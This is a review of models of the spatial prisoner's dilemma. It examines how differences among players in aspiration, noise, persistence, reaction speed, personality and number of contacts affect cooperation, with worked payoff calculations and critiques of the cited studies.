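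Both studies use the cost-and-benefit game, in which r is the cost of cooperating relative to the net gain from mutual cooperation. Players revise their strategies one at a time, and noise is 0.1 unless stated otherwise. On a square lattice without preference for high earners, cooperators die out at r = 0.022.

Perc and Wang ran most of their simulations at r = 0.02, just below that threshold, where cooperators make up 18 per cent of the population. When about half the players used u = 1, the share rose to 87 per cent. The rise in the critical r to 0.31 is a better measure of the gain, because near a threshold a small boost to cooperation greatly increases the share of cooperators.

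| Players who prefer high earners | u | Critical r | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.022 | 46 |
| About half | 1 | 0.31 | 4.2 |
| All | Very large | 0.35 | 3.9 |

Cooperators gain from a preference for successful neighbours, although it hurts them in the early rounds because defectors exploit them and often earn more. Perc and Wang found that only 20 to 30 per cent of cooperators survived the first phase, and that a deeper initial fall often led to a stronger recovery. In the uniform model at r = 0.03, cooperators died out without the preference. With u = 4, they fell to slightly more than 20 per cent of the population and then recovered to more than 80 per cent.

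Wang and Perc attribute the recovery to a feedback that weakens defectors. Once defectors have wiped out most cooperators, they have few left to exploit and their payoffs fall. The surviving cooperators are in clusters, where they earn well. A player inside a cluster who looks for a successful neighbour almost always finds another cooperator, so defectors cannot get in.

A diagonal border, where defectors normally advance, shows how this works. At r = 0.02, a cooperator on the border has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours and earns 1.96. Its cooperating neighbours, one row further in, earn 4 each, and its defecting neighbours earn 2.04 each. A defector on the border also has two neighbours of each kind, but the defectors behind it earn nothing.

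If players pick neighbours at random, the cooperator looks at a defector in half of its revisions and copies it with a probability of 69 per cent, so it switches in 34 per cent of its revisions. The defector switches in only 16 per cent, so defectors advance. With u = 1, the cooperator looks at a defector in only 12 per cent of its revisions and switches in 9 per cent, while the defector looks at a cooperator in 88 per cent and switches in 27 per cent, so cooperators advance.

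This reversal explains only part of the gain, since by the same calculation defectors advance along diagonals again once r exceeds about 0.05. At higher values of r, cooperators benefit from straight borders. At r = 0.3, a defector on a straight border earns 1.3 and the cooperator opposite earns 2.7, so the defector will almost certainly copy the cooperator if it compares their payoffs. With u = 1 it chooses that cooperator for comparison in 64 per cent of its revisions, compared with 25 per cent when it chooses a neighbour at random.

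### Noise and other networks

The preference for high earners also changes the effect of noise. Without it, cooperators on the square lattice withstand the highest r at a moderate noise level of about K = 0.38. With u = 1, cooperators instead do worst at a moderate noise level. Beyond that level, the critical r rises with noise and levels off only above K = 4.

Perc and Wang compare this reversal with the behaviour of lattices made of overlapping triangles, which also have no optimal noise level. They suggest that favouring some neighbours over others strengthens the links between groups of players, as if the network had changed.

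A simpler reason may also contribute. High noise makes the decision to copy more random, but in this model it does not affect how players choose a neighbour. Even if players decide at random whether to copy, they still mostly copy successful neighbours.

At very high noise, the model closely resembles death–birth updating, in which an individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their success. Perc and Wang quote the rule that cooperation spreads if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds the number of neighbours. This rule holds for death–birth updating under weak selection, where payoffs have only a slight effect. With four neighbours, r must be below 1/3. The thresholds of 0.31 and 0.35 are close to this value, but they come from simulations with low noise and strong payoff effects, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

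The preference also helps cooperators on other networks. Wang and Perc found that u = 1 raised the critical r on random regular and scale-free networks, while u = −0.2 lowered it. In the mixed model, the gains were smaller on random regular and small-world networks than on the lattice. Perc and Wang attribute this to the advantage cooperators already have on those networks.

### Whether the mixture matters

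Perc and Wang conclude that differences in aspiration could be crucial for cooperation to last among players who interact only with their neighbours. Their results much more strongly support the conclusion that cooperation does well when some or all players prefer successful neighbours.

A mixture is best only when the preference is strong. At u = 0.25, cooperation rose steadily with the share v of ambitious players and was highest when everyone was ambitious. At u = 1 on the square lattice, it peaked when about half were ambitious, but the difference between half and all was fairly small. Perc and Wang describe changing v as a minor adjustment and u as the main driving force. Uniform populations with a very strong preference also reached a critical r of 0.35, higher than the 0.31 of the best mixture at u = 1.

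The peak was weaker on the other two networks. At u = 0.5, cooperation was highest when nearly everyone was ambitious. At u = 1, it peaked when about 60% of players were ambitious, and the curve was much flatter than on the lattice. Perc and Wang's feedback explains why ambition helps cooperators, but not why a population with some unambitious players should cooperate more than one with none.

Perc and Wang also let aspirations evolve. Each player started with a value of u drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.167. A player who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied that neighbour's u. The spread of values narrowed sharply within a few hundred rounds, and eventually almost all players had the same value. Selection therefore removed the diversity that, according to the paper's title, promotes cooperation. Perc and Wang acknowledge that this version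 does not reproduce the benefit of mixed aspirations.

There is only weak evidence for their interpretation that selection favoured an intermediate aspiration. The final share of cooperators matched that of a uniform population with u = 1, which suggests that the surviving value was close to 1. That is three standard deviations above the starting mean, and only about one player in 740 started that high. Selection may instead have favoured the highest aspiration available. A wider starting distribution would show whether the value stops rising.

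### Dissatisfied players

Aspiration can also mean a target payoff. *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which a player keeps its strategy if it meets the target and otherwise tries to copy one of its nearest neighbours. Intermediate targets produced the most cooperation, and even a tiny initial fraction of cooperators could grow into a large majority.

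A lattice with four neighbours per player, a temptation of 1.1 and a target total payoff of 2 illustrates the reason. A cooperator at the corner of a cluster has two cooperating neighbours and earns exactly 2, so it is satisfied and keeps cooperating, even though a defector next to it may earn 2.2. Under ordinary imitation, clusters break down at such corners. A defector on a straight border earns only 1.1, so it is dissatisfied and may copy the cooperator opposite, which earns 3.

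If the target is zero, everyone is satisfied and nothing changes. If it is above 4.4, the highest possible payoff, everyone is always dissatisfied and the model becomes ordinary imitation. Only targets between these extremes protect cooperators while keeping most defectors dissatisfied.

In other models, dissatisfied players switch to the other strategy instead of copying anyone. *Promotion of cooperation induced by appropriate payoff aspirations in a small-world networked game* (Chen and Wang, 2008) studied such a model on Newman–Watts networks, which add long-range links to a ring without removing any of the original ones. Cooperation was highest at intermediate targets. At high targets it swung back and forth, because players keep switching strategy when no payoff reaches the target. *Cooperation in Networked Prisoner's Dilemma with Individual Learning Feedback* (Chen, Fu and Wang) used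 the same type of network and combined a deterministic switch of strategy with feedback between the score a player aspires to and the score it gets.

Dissatisfaction can also change a player's surroundings:

- In *Role of aspiration-induced migration in cooperation* (2011), players move if they earn less than the target. An optimal target exists on random, small-world and scale-free networks, and its value depends on how many sites are occupied.
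- In Shen, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration-based coevolution of link weight promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, a player strengthens a link that pays more than the target and weakens one that pays less. A suitable target keeps cooperation at a high plateau.
- In *Aspiration-Based Partner Switching Boosts Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, players change partners according to how their payoffs compare with their aspirations, and moderate aspirations work best.

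These results concern the level of aspiration, and they say little about differences between players. The partner-switching study leaves personal aspirations to later work.

### A theorem about personal targets

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, studied what happens when every player has its own target. One randomly chosen player at a time compares its average payoff per interaction, π, with its target, α, and switches strategy with probability

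$$g\big(\beta(\alpha-\pi)\big)$$

where g is an increasing function and β is the strength of selection. The further a player falls short of its target, the more likely it is to switch. Each player can have its own g as well as its own target, and any network with links of any weight is allowed. The targets never change.

Under weak selection, meaning that β is close to zero, cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run if

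$$R+S > T+P$$

and less than half if the inequality is reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so the condition never holds. Neither the spread of targets nor the structure of the network can give cooperators a majority.

The proof starts from β = 0, where payoffs have no effect. Each player then switches at random, independently of the others, and is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector at any moment. On average, half of its neighbours cooperate, however many it has. A cooperator's expected payoff per interaction is therefore (R + S)/2, and a defector's is (T + P)/2. A small positive β makes players slightly quicker to leave the strategy with the lower payoff. A player's target has the same effect on its chance of leaving either strategy, so the target cancels out.

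The theorem uses a different measure of success from the critical temptation. Players switch without needing a model to copy, so neither strategy can die out. If g has the same S-shaped form as the Fermi rule, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the share of cooperators as

$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{16}(R+S-T-P)$$

With a temptation of 1.1 and β = 0.01, 49.99 per cent of players cooperate. On a square lattice, players who imitate others would all end up defecting at this temptation. The higher figure mostly reflects players switching strategy almost at random, so it does not mean that cooperators are doing well.

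Differences in targets do matter if they depend on strategy. When defectors have the target α_D and cooperators have α_C, cooperators form the majority if

$$\alpha_D-\alpha_C > \frac{T+P-R-S}{2}$$

In the cost-and-benefit game, the right-hand side is the cost of cooperating. Defectors with higher aspirations are dissatisfied more often, so they switch strategy more often. But a player's aspiration then has to change whenever its strategy does, and the model includes no reason why defecting should raise it.

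### Why imitation gives different answers

Under imitation, the outcome depends heavily on the network because neighbours who copy one another come to share a strategy. Cooperators then meet other cooperators more often than chance would predict. Theorists summarise this effect in a number σ, the structure coefficient, and under weak selection cooperators prevail if

$$\sigma R+S > T+\sigma P$$

In the cost-and-benefit game, cooperation is favoured only if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). Under death–birth updating on a large network where everyone has four neighbours, σ is 5/3, so the ratio must exceed 4. Players who judge only their own payoffs do not become similar to their neighbours as players do under death–birth updating. Zhou and colleagues proved that σ is then exactly 1 on every network, so no benefit is large enough.

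However, they also showed that cooperators cannot prevail on any weighted network under weak selection when players imitate by comparing payoffs in pairs, as in the Fermi rule. The lattice results with rank and with a preference for high earners rely on strong selection, where small differences in payoff often decide who copies whom.

Zhou and colleagues compared self-evaluation with imitation on all 112 connected networks of six players. They set S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 and looked for the reward R at which cooperation and defection become equally common. When players judged their own payoffs, this value was the same whether all six used the same switching function or each used a different one. Under imitation, giving just one player a different function changed it.

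They also simulated 1,000 players on random, regular and scale-free networks, with equal or unequal link weights. The share of cooperators rose past one half at R = 6 in every case, as the theorem predicts. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when R is below 5, so cooperators were a minority throughout that range.

### When payoffs matter more

The theorem holds only for weak selection. A simple calculation shows how much the target can matter when selection is stronger. Suppose each player in a large well-mixed population meets one random partner per round and switches strategy whenever its payoff is below the target. All players have the same target, make no mistakes and revise their strategies one at a time.

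| Target | Dissatisfied players | Share of cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below S | None | Unchanged |
| Between S and P | Cooperators who meet a defector | 0% |
| Between P and R | Everyone who meets a defector | 50% |
| Between R and T | Everyone except defectors who meet a cooperator | 38% |
| Above T | Everyone | 50% |

The share of cooperators jumps when the target crosses one of the payoffs. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023) analyses a more general version of the well-mixed model, with a uniform target and some uncertainty in players' decisions. In that model, cooperation undergoes both abrupt and continuous transitions as the target and the degree of rationality change.

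Mixing targets does not necessarily give cooperators an advantage. If half the players in the example have a target between S and P and the other half have one between P and R, the first half ends up defecting and the second half cooperates 50 per cent of the time. The population's share of cooperators is then 25 per cent, the average of the shares in the two uniform populations.

*Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (2018) shows that this kind of averaging holds generally under weak selection when players differ in their switching functions. The outcome in a mixed population is the average of the outcomes in the uniform populations, weighted by how common each function is. In public goods games the prediction remained accurate under stronger selection, though structured populations deviated from it when selection was very strong. Wherever the rule holds, a mixture cannot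 produce more cooperation than its best component would alone. In Perc and Wang's imitation model, by contrast, a half-ambitious population at u = 1 on the square lattice cooperated slightly more than a fully ambitious one and far more than one with no ambitious players.

Players' targets may also change in response to their payoffs, as in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*. The outcome still depends on the initial targets. Low ones lead to stable coexistence of cooperators and defectors, while high ones allow defectors to spread.

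Target payoffs may be more useful where players are unequal in other respects. Foster and colleagues (2026) found a limit on cooperation under imitation and proved that switching based on a single shared target belongs to a family of rules that can exceed it. *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration driven learning* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2024) considers players who differ in their endowments and productivity. Learning from aspirations led to more cooperation than learning from payoffs over a wide range of inequality. High aspirations favoured cooperation when the more productive players also had the larger endowments.

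## Differences in personality

Aspiration is one of several lasting traits that modellers have given to players. Others include how cooperative a player is, how carefully it compares payoffs, how firmly it keeps to a strategy and how quickly it drops a bad partner. These traits affect how a player behaves, whereas rank affects the payoff from that behaviour.

A mixed population can cooperate more than a uniform one either because the variation itself helps or because the mixture happens to contain more of a useful trait. Only a comparison that keeps the trait's average constant can distinguish these explanations, and several of the models below do not include one.

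### Partial cooperators

Huang and Han (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation with the diversity of cooperation tendencies*, let players cooperate by degrees. Each player has a level s between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/m, and acts as a cooperator in proportion s and as a defector in proportion 1 − s. Against a partner with level s′, it earns

$$s'\,[\,s+(1-s)\,b\,]$$

With m = 1, only full cooperators and full defectors exist. The simulations used a square lattice of 100 by 100 players, the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 and synchronous updating. Players copy each other's levels, so s is a strategy that spreads rather than a fixed trait.

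With only one level (m = 1), cooperators died out once the temptation b passed about 1.02. With more levels, some cooperation survived up to about 1.13, but increasing m beyond a certain point didn't help further. Huang and Han then varied the noise as well and found that cooperators survived at much higher temptations.

A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that only one level s remains alongside full defectors. Two partial cooperators earn s[b − s(b − 1)] from each other, a defector earns sb from a partial cooperator, and the other two payoffs are zero. Dividing by the first payoff gives the ordinary game with a temptation of

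$$b'=\frac{b}{b-s(b-1)}$$

| m | Lowest level above 0 | Temptation b at which cooperators still survived | Equivalent temptation b′ at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Below 1.04 | Below 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.038 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.038 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1.42 | 1.038 |

The equivalent temptation is the same in every row, so partial cooperators resist defectors no better than full cooperators do. They face a weaker temptation because they also exploit one another a little, which narrows the gap between their payoff and a defector's. But this keeps the level of cooperation low, and at b = 1.42 the survivors cooperate only one eighth of the time.

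The calculation also explains why, as Huang and Han found, cooperators do best with more levels when players compare payoffs more precisely. They suggest that players need this precision to tell neighbouring levels apart, but partial cooperators also earn less. At s = 1/8 and b = 1.42, their payoffs are about a sixth of the usual size, which under the Fermi rule has the same effect as multiplying the noise by six.

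Variety does not last in this model. At b = 1.02 with m = 8, only the level 0.875 survived in the long run, and at higher temptations lower levels replaced it. The initial variety supplies the levels that selection acts on, and a population that started with only the surviving level and full defectors should do about as well. Huang and Han add that intermediate levels reduce swings in payoff while clusters form, which may help cooperators survive the early rounds.

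### Careful and careless players

In the Fermi rule, the noise K describes how carefully a player compares payoffs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *Diversity of rationality affects cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, gave each player its own noise level, which depends on its degree z:

$$K_i = K_0\,\frac{z_i^{\beta}}{\langle z^{\beta}\rangle}$$

The angle brackets denote the average over all players, so the average noise is K₀ for any β. Hubs are the most careful players when β is negative and the most careless when it is positive. The 4,225 players were on a Barabási–Albert network with an average degree of four, and each player's payoff was the sum over all contacts.

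With equal noise for everyone (β = 0) and K₀ = 1, cooperators dominated at every temptation between 1 and 2. Cooperation fell sharply when K₀ rose to 12 or 60. With β = −1, cooperation hardly changed as K₀ rose, even to 60, and cooperators took over completely across a broad range of temptations.

Positive values of β had a less regular effect. As β increased, cooperation collapsed and then recovered. Chen and colleagues call the gap between collapse and recovery a "cooperation crisis", and it widens when the average noise or the temptation is higher. They trace it to players of intermediate degree. The table shows why, with estimates based on the standard degree distribution for this kind of network with K₀ = 1.

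| β | Noise at degree 2 | Noise at degree 30 | Noise at degree 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 21 | 690 |
| 6 | Almost 0 | About 0.1 or less | Thousands |

A player with 30 contacts is most careless when β is around 2. At higher β, the few largest hubs take up nearly all the noise, and because the average noise level is fixed, everyone else becomes careful again.

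Carelessness among well-connected players favours defectors. If b is 1.4 and three quarters of every player's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator with 30 contacts earns 22.5 and a defecting neighbour with two contacts earns 2.1. At a noise of 1, the cooperator copies this neighbour about once in 700 million comparisons, but at a noise of 21 it does so in 27 per cent. A defector with 30 contacts earns 31.5 and, at a noise of 21, copies a cooperating neighbour with two contacts in only 19 per cent of comparisons. Well-connected players therefore drift towards defection, and their many careful neighbours copy them.

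Cooperation recovers at large β even though the hubs choose almost at random. When a careless hub defects, its careful neighbours copy it, and the hub's payoff collapses. The neighbours then return to cooperation because other cooperators nearby earn more, and the hub, now surrounded by cooperators, soon copies one of them. When β is negative, the hubs themselves respond to payoffs. A defecting hub's payoff falls as its neighbours turn to defection, and it readily copies any neighbour that still cooperates and earns slightly more.

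Because the average noise is constant, these changes come entirely from how the noise is distributed. Variation alone does not help. At K₀ = 1, equal noise already sustains cooperation at every level of temptation, so unequal noise can do little except reduce cooperation. At high average noise, unequal noise helps if the poorly connected players have most of it.

### Persistent players

Players may also differ in persistence, their reluctance to change strategy. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) models persistence as the weight θ_i that player i gives its own strategy when revising it. The player divides the remaining 1 − θ_i equally among s_i of its neighbours, then picks its own or a neighbour's strategy with probability proportional to the strategy's weight times its holder's success. Because selection is weak, success has little effect,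 and the player keeps its own strategy with probability close to θ_i.

On scale-free networks, cooperators needed a lower benefit-to-cost ratio when persistence rose with degree, and a higher one when the best-connected players were the least persistent. When average persistence was low, however, cooperators did slightly better if the best-connected players were the least persistent. On regular networks, the distribution of persistence made no difference.

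Wang also kept the total number of consulted neighbours fixed and varied how it was divided among players. On uneven networks, cooperation did best when hubs consulted more neighbours. The worst distribution could favour spite, in which a player pays a cost to harm its partners. On a regular network, giving everyone the same number was best, although the differences were small.

A cooperator rarely outperforms its direct neighbours because they receive its benefits. It has a better chance against its neighbours' neighbours, who compete with it to be copied by the player between them. This competition does not occur if that player consults only one neighbour, and it becomes more important as the player consults more. On an uneven network, where this competition occurs also matters.

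The lack of an effect on regular networks seems to conflict with work on the spatial game. Huang and Han cite Bi and Yang's *Heterogeneity of strategy persistence promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2023) as an example of the benefits of differences between players. Both findings can be right, because Wang's result assumes that payoffs barely affect copying, whereas in simulations on lattices they usually affect it strongly.

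Differences in persistence could help on a lattice by creating leaders. If one player's persistence cuts its chance of copying to a tenth of the normal rate, a normal neighbour with the same payoff copies it ten times as often as it copies the neighbour. The persistent player then resembles a high-ranked player in Perc and Szolnoki's model, whose followers copy its strategy and so raise its payoff if it cooperates and lower it if it defects. *Leaders should be more persistent in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2018) connects persistence and leadership directly, and *Aspiration-dependent strategy persistence promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) makes persistence depend on a player's aspiration.

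In *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation*, Zhang found that stubborn cooperators and stubborn defectors both inhibit cooperation in the spatial game, and that stubborn cooperators inhibit it more. A small amount of noise can counter this effect.

The harm from stubborn cooperators is surprising, but the payoffs may explain it. An ordinary cooperator stranded among defectors soon switches to defection, and its neighbours stop earning b from it. A stubborn one keeps giving each of them b, so defectors near clusters always have a partner to exploit. At a temptation of b = 1.1, a defector between a cluster's border and a stubborn cooperator earns 2.2, more than the 2 that a cooperator earns at the cluster's corner.

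### Dropping unwanted partners

The networks so far have been fixed. Sven Van Segbroeck, Francisco Santos, Tom Lenaerts and Jorge Pacheco studied players who can replace their partners and differ in how quickly they do so.

Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, placed 1,000 players on a random network with 30 links each. Every player, cooperator or defector, wants to keep links to cooperators and get rid of links to defectors. A dissatisfied player tries to move the link to a random neighbour of its old partner. Its willingness to act is η, between 0 and 1. If A is dissatisfied with B, it moves the link with probability

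$$q_A=\eta_A(1-\eta_B)+\eta_A\eta_B\,p_A$$

The first term covers cases in which only A acts. The second covers cases in which both act and A wins the contest, with probability p_A calculated from their payoffs using the Fermi formula. When a partner is satisfied, its willingness η applies to keeping the link. A cooperator with η = 1 therefore always escapes from a defector with η = 0. If the defector also has η = 1 and the two earn similar amounts, the cooperator escapes in only about half of its attempts.

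Cooperators did best when they were eager to move links and defectors were not. When only defectors moved links, cooperators fared worse than when both types did, but better than on a fixed network. Defectors' search for partners to exploit makes the number of links per player uneven, and Van Segbroeck and colleagues attribute the cooperators' gain over the fixed network to this unevenness.

In follow-up work, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2009) tested the effect of diversity more directly by varying the number of reaction speeds in the population. According to the press release *How to create less selfish societies?* (2009), with only two speeds, most of the population became slow defectors, whose links with cooperators lasted longest. The few remaining cooperators were mostly fast, since they spent less time with defectors.

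When speeds varied almost continuously between the same two extremes, cooperators came to dominate. Faster defectors now survived too, and because links to these defectors ended sooner, they gave cooperators an "escape hatch". The press release does not explain why faster defectors survive. One likely reason is that a defector only slightly faster than the slowest earns almost as much, so imitation removes it slowly.

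Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2011) report that adding ways of responding to bad partners always promotes cooperation. This is the best evidence in the group that variation itself helps, since the added response speeds lie between existing ones and need not change the average. *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure* extends the finding to all two-player social dilemmas. In *Different Reactions to Adverse Neighborhoods in Games of Cooperation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) found that replacing links generally helped cooperation more than moving to a new place, but that a mixture of the two worked better than replacing links alone.

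The surviving cooperators still differ in reaction speed, although selection often removes the diversity it acts on, as it did with the partial cooperators. Reaction speed affects a player's payoff only through links that someone wants to end. Once the last defector has gone, every link joins two cooperators and nobody wants to end any of them. Fast and slow players then earn the same, so imitation favours neither.

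The 2008 simulations support this argument. Players started with η spread evenly between 0 and 1, and players who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied the neighbour's η. At temptations below 1.8, cooperation prevailed and the distribution of η hardly changed. Between 1.8 and 2.1, cooperators and defectors were closely matched and η rose among both, which Van Segbroeck and colleagues call an arms race for swiftness. Above 2.1, defectors won and the pressure to react quickly faded. These values cannot be compared with lattice thresholds, because players could leave their partners and payoffs had only a slight effect on copying.

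By this argument, selection does not remove diversity in η, but chance still can. Under the Fermi rule, players with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, and each copy replaces one value of η with another. In a finite population, this random copying would eventually leave a single value unless new ones appeared. The study measured η as soon as all players shared a strategy, so it did not follow this slower process. *Perceptual rationality* describes a more durable form of diversity, in which players in a public goods game evolve consistent ways of perceiving costs and benefits. No type is stable against all the others, so the mixture keeps shifting.

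Pacheco used the 2009 results to contrast democracies with dictatorships, while calling such extrapolation "both unreasonable and inescapable". "Unreasonable" is the more accurate word, because the model varies only how fast players drop partners and contains no government that could restrict them.

### Extraversion, openness and agreeableness

Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, used three of the Big Five, the five broad traits with which psychologists commonly describe personality. Each player has a fixed score between 0 and 1 on each trait:

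- Extraversion (E) sets the number of partners a player wants, from 1 to 10.
- Openness sets how widely it looks for partners beyond the partners of its partners.
- Agreeableness (A) sets how willing it is to cooperate with someone it does not know.

Players do not copy one another. They remember how each partner has treated them, and they cooperate with probability

$$p = qA+(1-q)\,\frac{n_C+A/2}{n_C+n_D+1/2}$$

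where n_C and n_D count the times that the partner has cooperated and defected. The weight q sets how much a player relies on its disposition instead of its experience. Suppose a player with A = 0.5 has met a partner who defected four times out of four. It cooperates with probability 14 per cent if q = 0.2, but 41 per cent if q = 0.8.

Each link takes 2 points per turn from each of the two players, so mutual cooperation earns a net +1, mutual defection −1, exploiting a cooperator +3 and being exploited −2. Players with too many partners drop some, and are most likely to drop those with the worst records. Abián and colleagues simulated 30, 100 or 200 players for 300 turns, with 20 runs for each setting. The table gives results for 100 players at q = 0.5.

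| Population | Average total payoff | Correlation between extraversion and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 330 | 0.66 |
| High extraversion | 460 | 0.47 |
| Low extraversion | 203 | 0.77 |
| High agreeableness | 903 | 0.93 |
| Low agreeableness | −382 | −0.74 |

Extraversion raises a player's payoff when most partners cooperate and lowers it when they don't, because extraverted players have more partners. In the population with low agreeableness, every player ended with a loss. Openness had almost no effect on payoffs.

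Whether agreeable players get higher payoffs depends on q. In balanced populations of 100, the correlation between agreeableness and payoff was 0.72 at q = 0.2, 0.24 at q = 0.5 and −0.75 at q = 0.8. Agreeable players who respond to experience stop cooperating with exploiters and keep good partners, while those who follow their disposition keep being exploited. At q = 0.5, the advantage took about 45 turns on average to appear in highly agreeable populations and about 10 in disagreeable ones. Agreeable players in cooperative populations also tended to link with one another, though only weakly.

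These results concern the average level of each trait. The "high" and "low" populations had average scores of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.5, while the standard deviation barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.13. The design shows which personalities prosper in which populations, but it cannot show whether differences in personality promote cooperation, because it has no population of identical players for comparison.

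The traits are based only indirectly on data. Abián and colleagues cite psychological studies that link extraversion to larger social networks, agreeableness to cooperation, and openness to more varied contacts. But they drew the scores from theoretical distributions, treated the three traits as independent and chose the formulas themselves. Nobody has fitted the model to the types of players seen in experiments. Abián and colleagues also tested only one set of payoffs and limit their claims accordingly.

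Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, assigned personalities to language models. Each of the 50 players was a copy of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model, with a prompt describing one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. In games between pairs, the "thinking" types cooperated 22 per cent of the time and the "feeling" types 76 per cent. Over 20 rounds, the thinking types earned slightly more, 45.5 points against 41.2.

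On scale-free networks, cooperation depended on where each personality type was placed. Changing the personalities of the hubs, about a tenth of the players, raised cooperation from 28 to 67 per cent. The best-connected tenth of players in such networks accounts for roughly a third of all link ends. If hubs switched from thinking to feeling types and nobody else reacted, cooperation would rise by only about 17 percentage points. The rest presumably came from neighbours responding to the hubs' behaviour. Players in this model see their partners' past choices and their neighbours' recent ones, so they can respond without copying anyone.

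The intervention changes both the mix of personalities and their placement, so it does not isolate the effect of variation either. The size of the intervention also depends on the language model. Qiu found that some models exaggerate the differences between personality types and others understate them, and chose LLaMA-3.2-3B because it fell in between.

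## Differences in the number of contacts

In Qiu's simulations, changing the personalities of a few hubs changed behaviour across the whole network. Hubs can be just as influential when players differ only in how many contacts they have. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated 10,000 players on Barabási–Albert networks, which grow by preferential attachment. Each player added up the payoffs from all its contacts, and players copied one another by proportional imitation. Cooperators made up more than 80 per cent of the population except when the temptation b was large. On regular networks, cooperators nearly died out.

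### Why hubs tend to cooperate

With b = 1.5, a hub with 20 contacts, half of whom cooperate, earns 10 if it cooperates and 15 if it defects. Most of its neighbours have only two or three contacts and earn little, so they tend to copy the hub whatever it does. Proportional imitation divides the gap between two payoffs by 20 × 1.5 = 30. A cooperating neighbour who earns 1 and compares itself with the defecting hub therefore copies it with a probability of 14/30, or 47 per cent. Each neighbour who switches to defection lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5, so that payoff falls towards 0.

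A defecting neighbour who earns 1.5 copies the cooperating hub with a probability of 8.5/30, or 28 per cent. Each neighbour who switches to cooperation adds 1 to the hub's income, which rises towards 20. The same feedback protects high-ranked cooperators on Perc and Szolnoki's lattice, but their high income comes from a multiplier, while a hub earns more because it plays more games.

A defecting hub with few cooperators left to exploit is easy to convert, but converting it does not restore cooperation by itself. If the hub switches when only one of its contacts cooperates, it earns 1, while each defecting neighbour earns at least 1.5 by exploiting it, so none of them copies it. If two contacts cooperate, the hub earns 2, which is more than a neighbour earns by exploiting the hub alone, and some neighbours begin to copy it. Recovery therefore depends on cooperators from elsewhere in the network.

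The feedback also depends on hubs earning more than other players. Dividing payoffs by degree or deducting payoff for each contact reduces or removes that advantage. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) shows that under normalised payoffs cooperators still reach the hubs but cannot hold them. Wang, who averages payoffs and assumes weak selection, writes that the prevailing view is that unequal degrees suppress cooperation. In *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, that view holds for fixed networks, but unequal degrees can help cooperation when the links change over time.

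Unequal degrees help cooperation only if neighbours also keep the strategy they have copied. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) reports that unequal degrees generally make the payoff condition for cooperation easier to meet. But when players on such networks often change strategy at random, selection of any strength fails to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

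### Links between hubs

Santos and Pacheco compared three kinds of network to find out which features of preferential attachment matter.

| Network | Best-connected players | How links are arranged | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | About 200 contacts | The oldest players are hubs and link to one another | Highest |
| Same degrees, links shuffled | About 200 contacts | At random | Lower |
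| Uniform attachment (newcomers choose any player with equal probability) | About 20 contacts | Older players link to one another, but none is a large hub | Lower |

The contact numbers are estimates from the standard formulas for 10,000 players with an average degree of four. Cooperation was weaker without the large hubs or without their arrangement, so a scale-free degree distribution explains only part of the effect.

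Szabó and Fáth explain the value of links between hubs by considering two connected hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, each with many poorly connected neighbours. Suppose that both have 20 contacts, half of whom cooperate, and that b is again 1.5. The defecting hub earns 15 and the cooperating hub earns 10, so at first the cooperating hub might copy the defector. But it compares itself with the defector only once in 20 rounds on average, and then copies it with a probability of 5/30, so the chance of copying is about 0.8 per cent per round.

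Players with few contacts react much faster than hubs. A cooperating neighbour with two contacts compares itself with the defecting hub every second round on average and switches to defection with a probability of about 23 per cent per round. The defecting hub therefore usually loses most of its income long before it converts the cooperating hub. Once the cooperating hub is the only player left to exploit, the defecting hub earns 1.5 against the cooperating hub's 19 or so, and it switches to cooperation in 58 per cent of its comparisons with that hub. The link between the hubs also gives the converted hub one of the two cooperating contacts it needs to win back its neighbours.

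Accounts differ on how much cooperation depends on these links. Szabó and Fáth write that cooperation disappears if they are cut. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, write that cooperation falls notably but remains higher than on regular networks. Their simulations on shuffled networks support the milder description.

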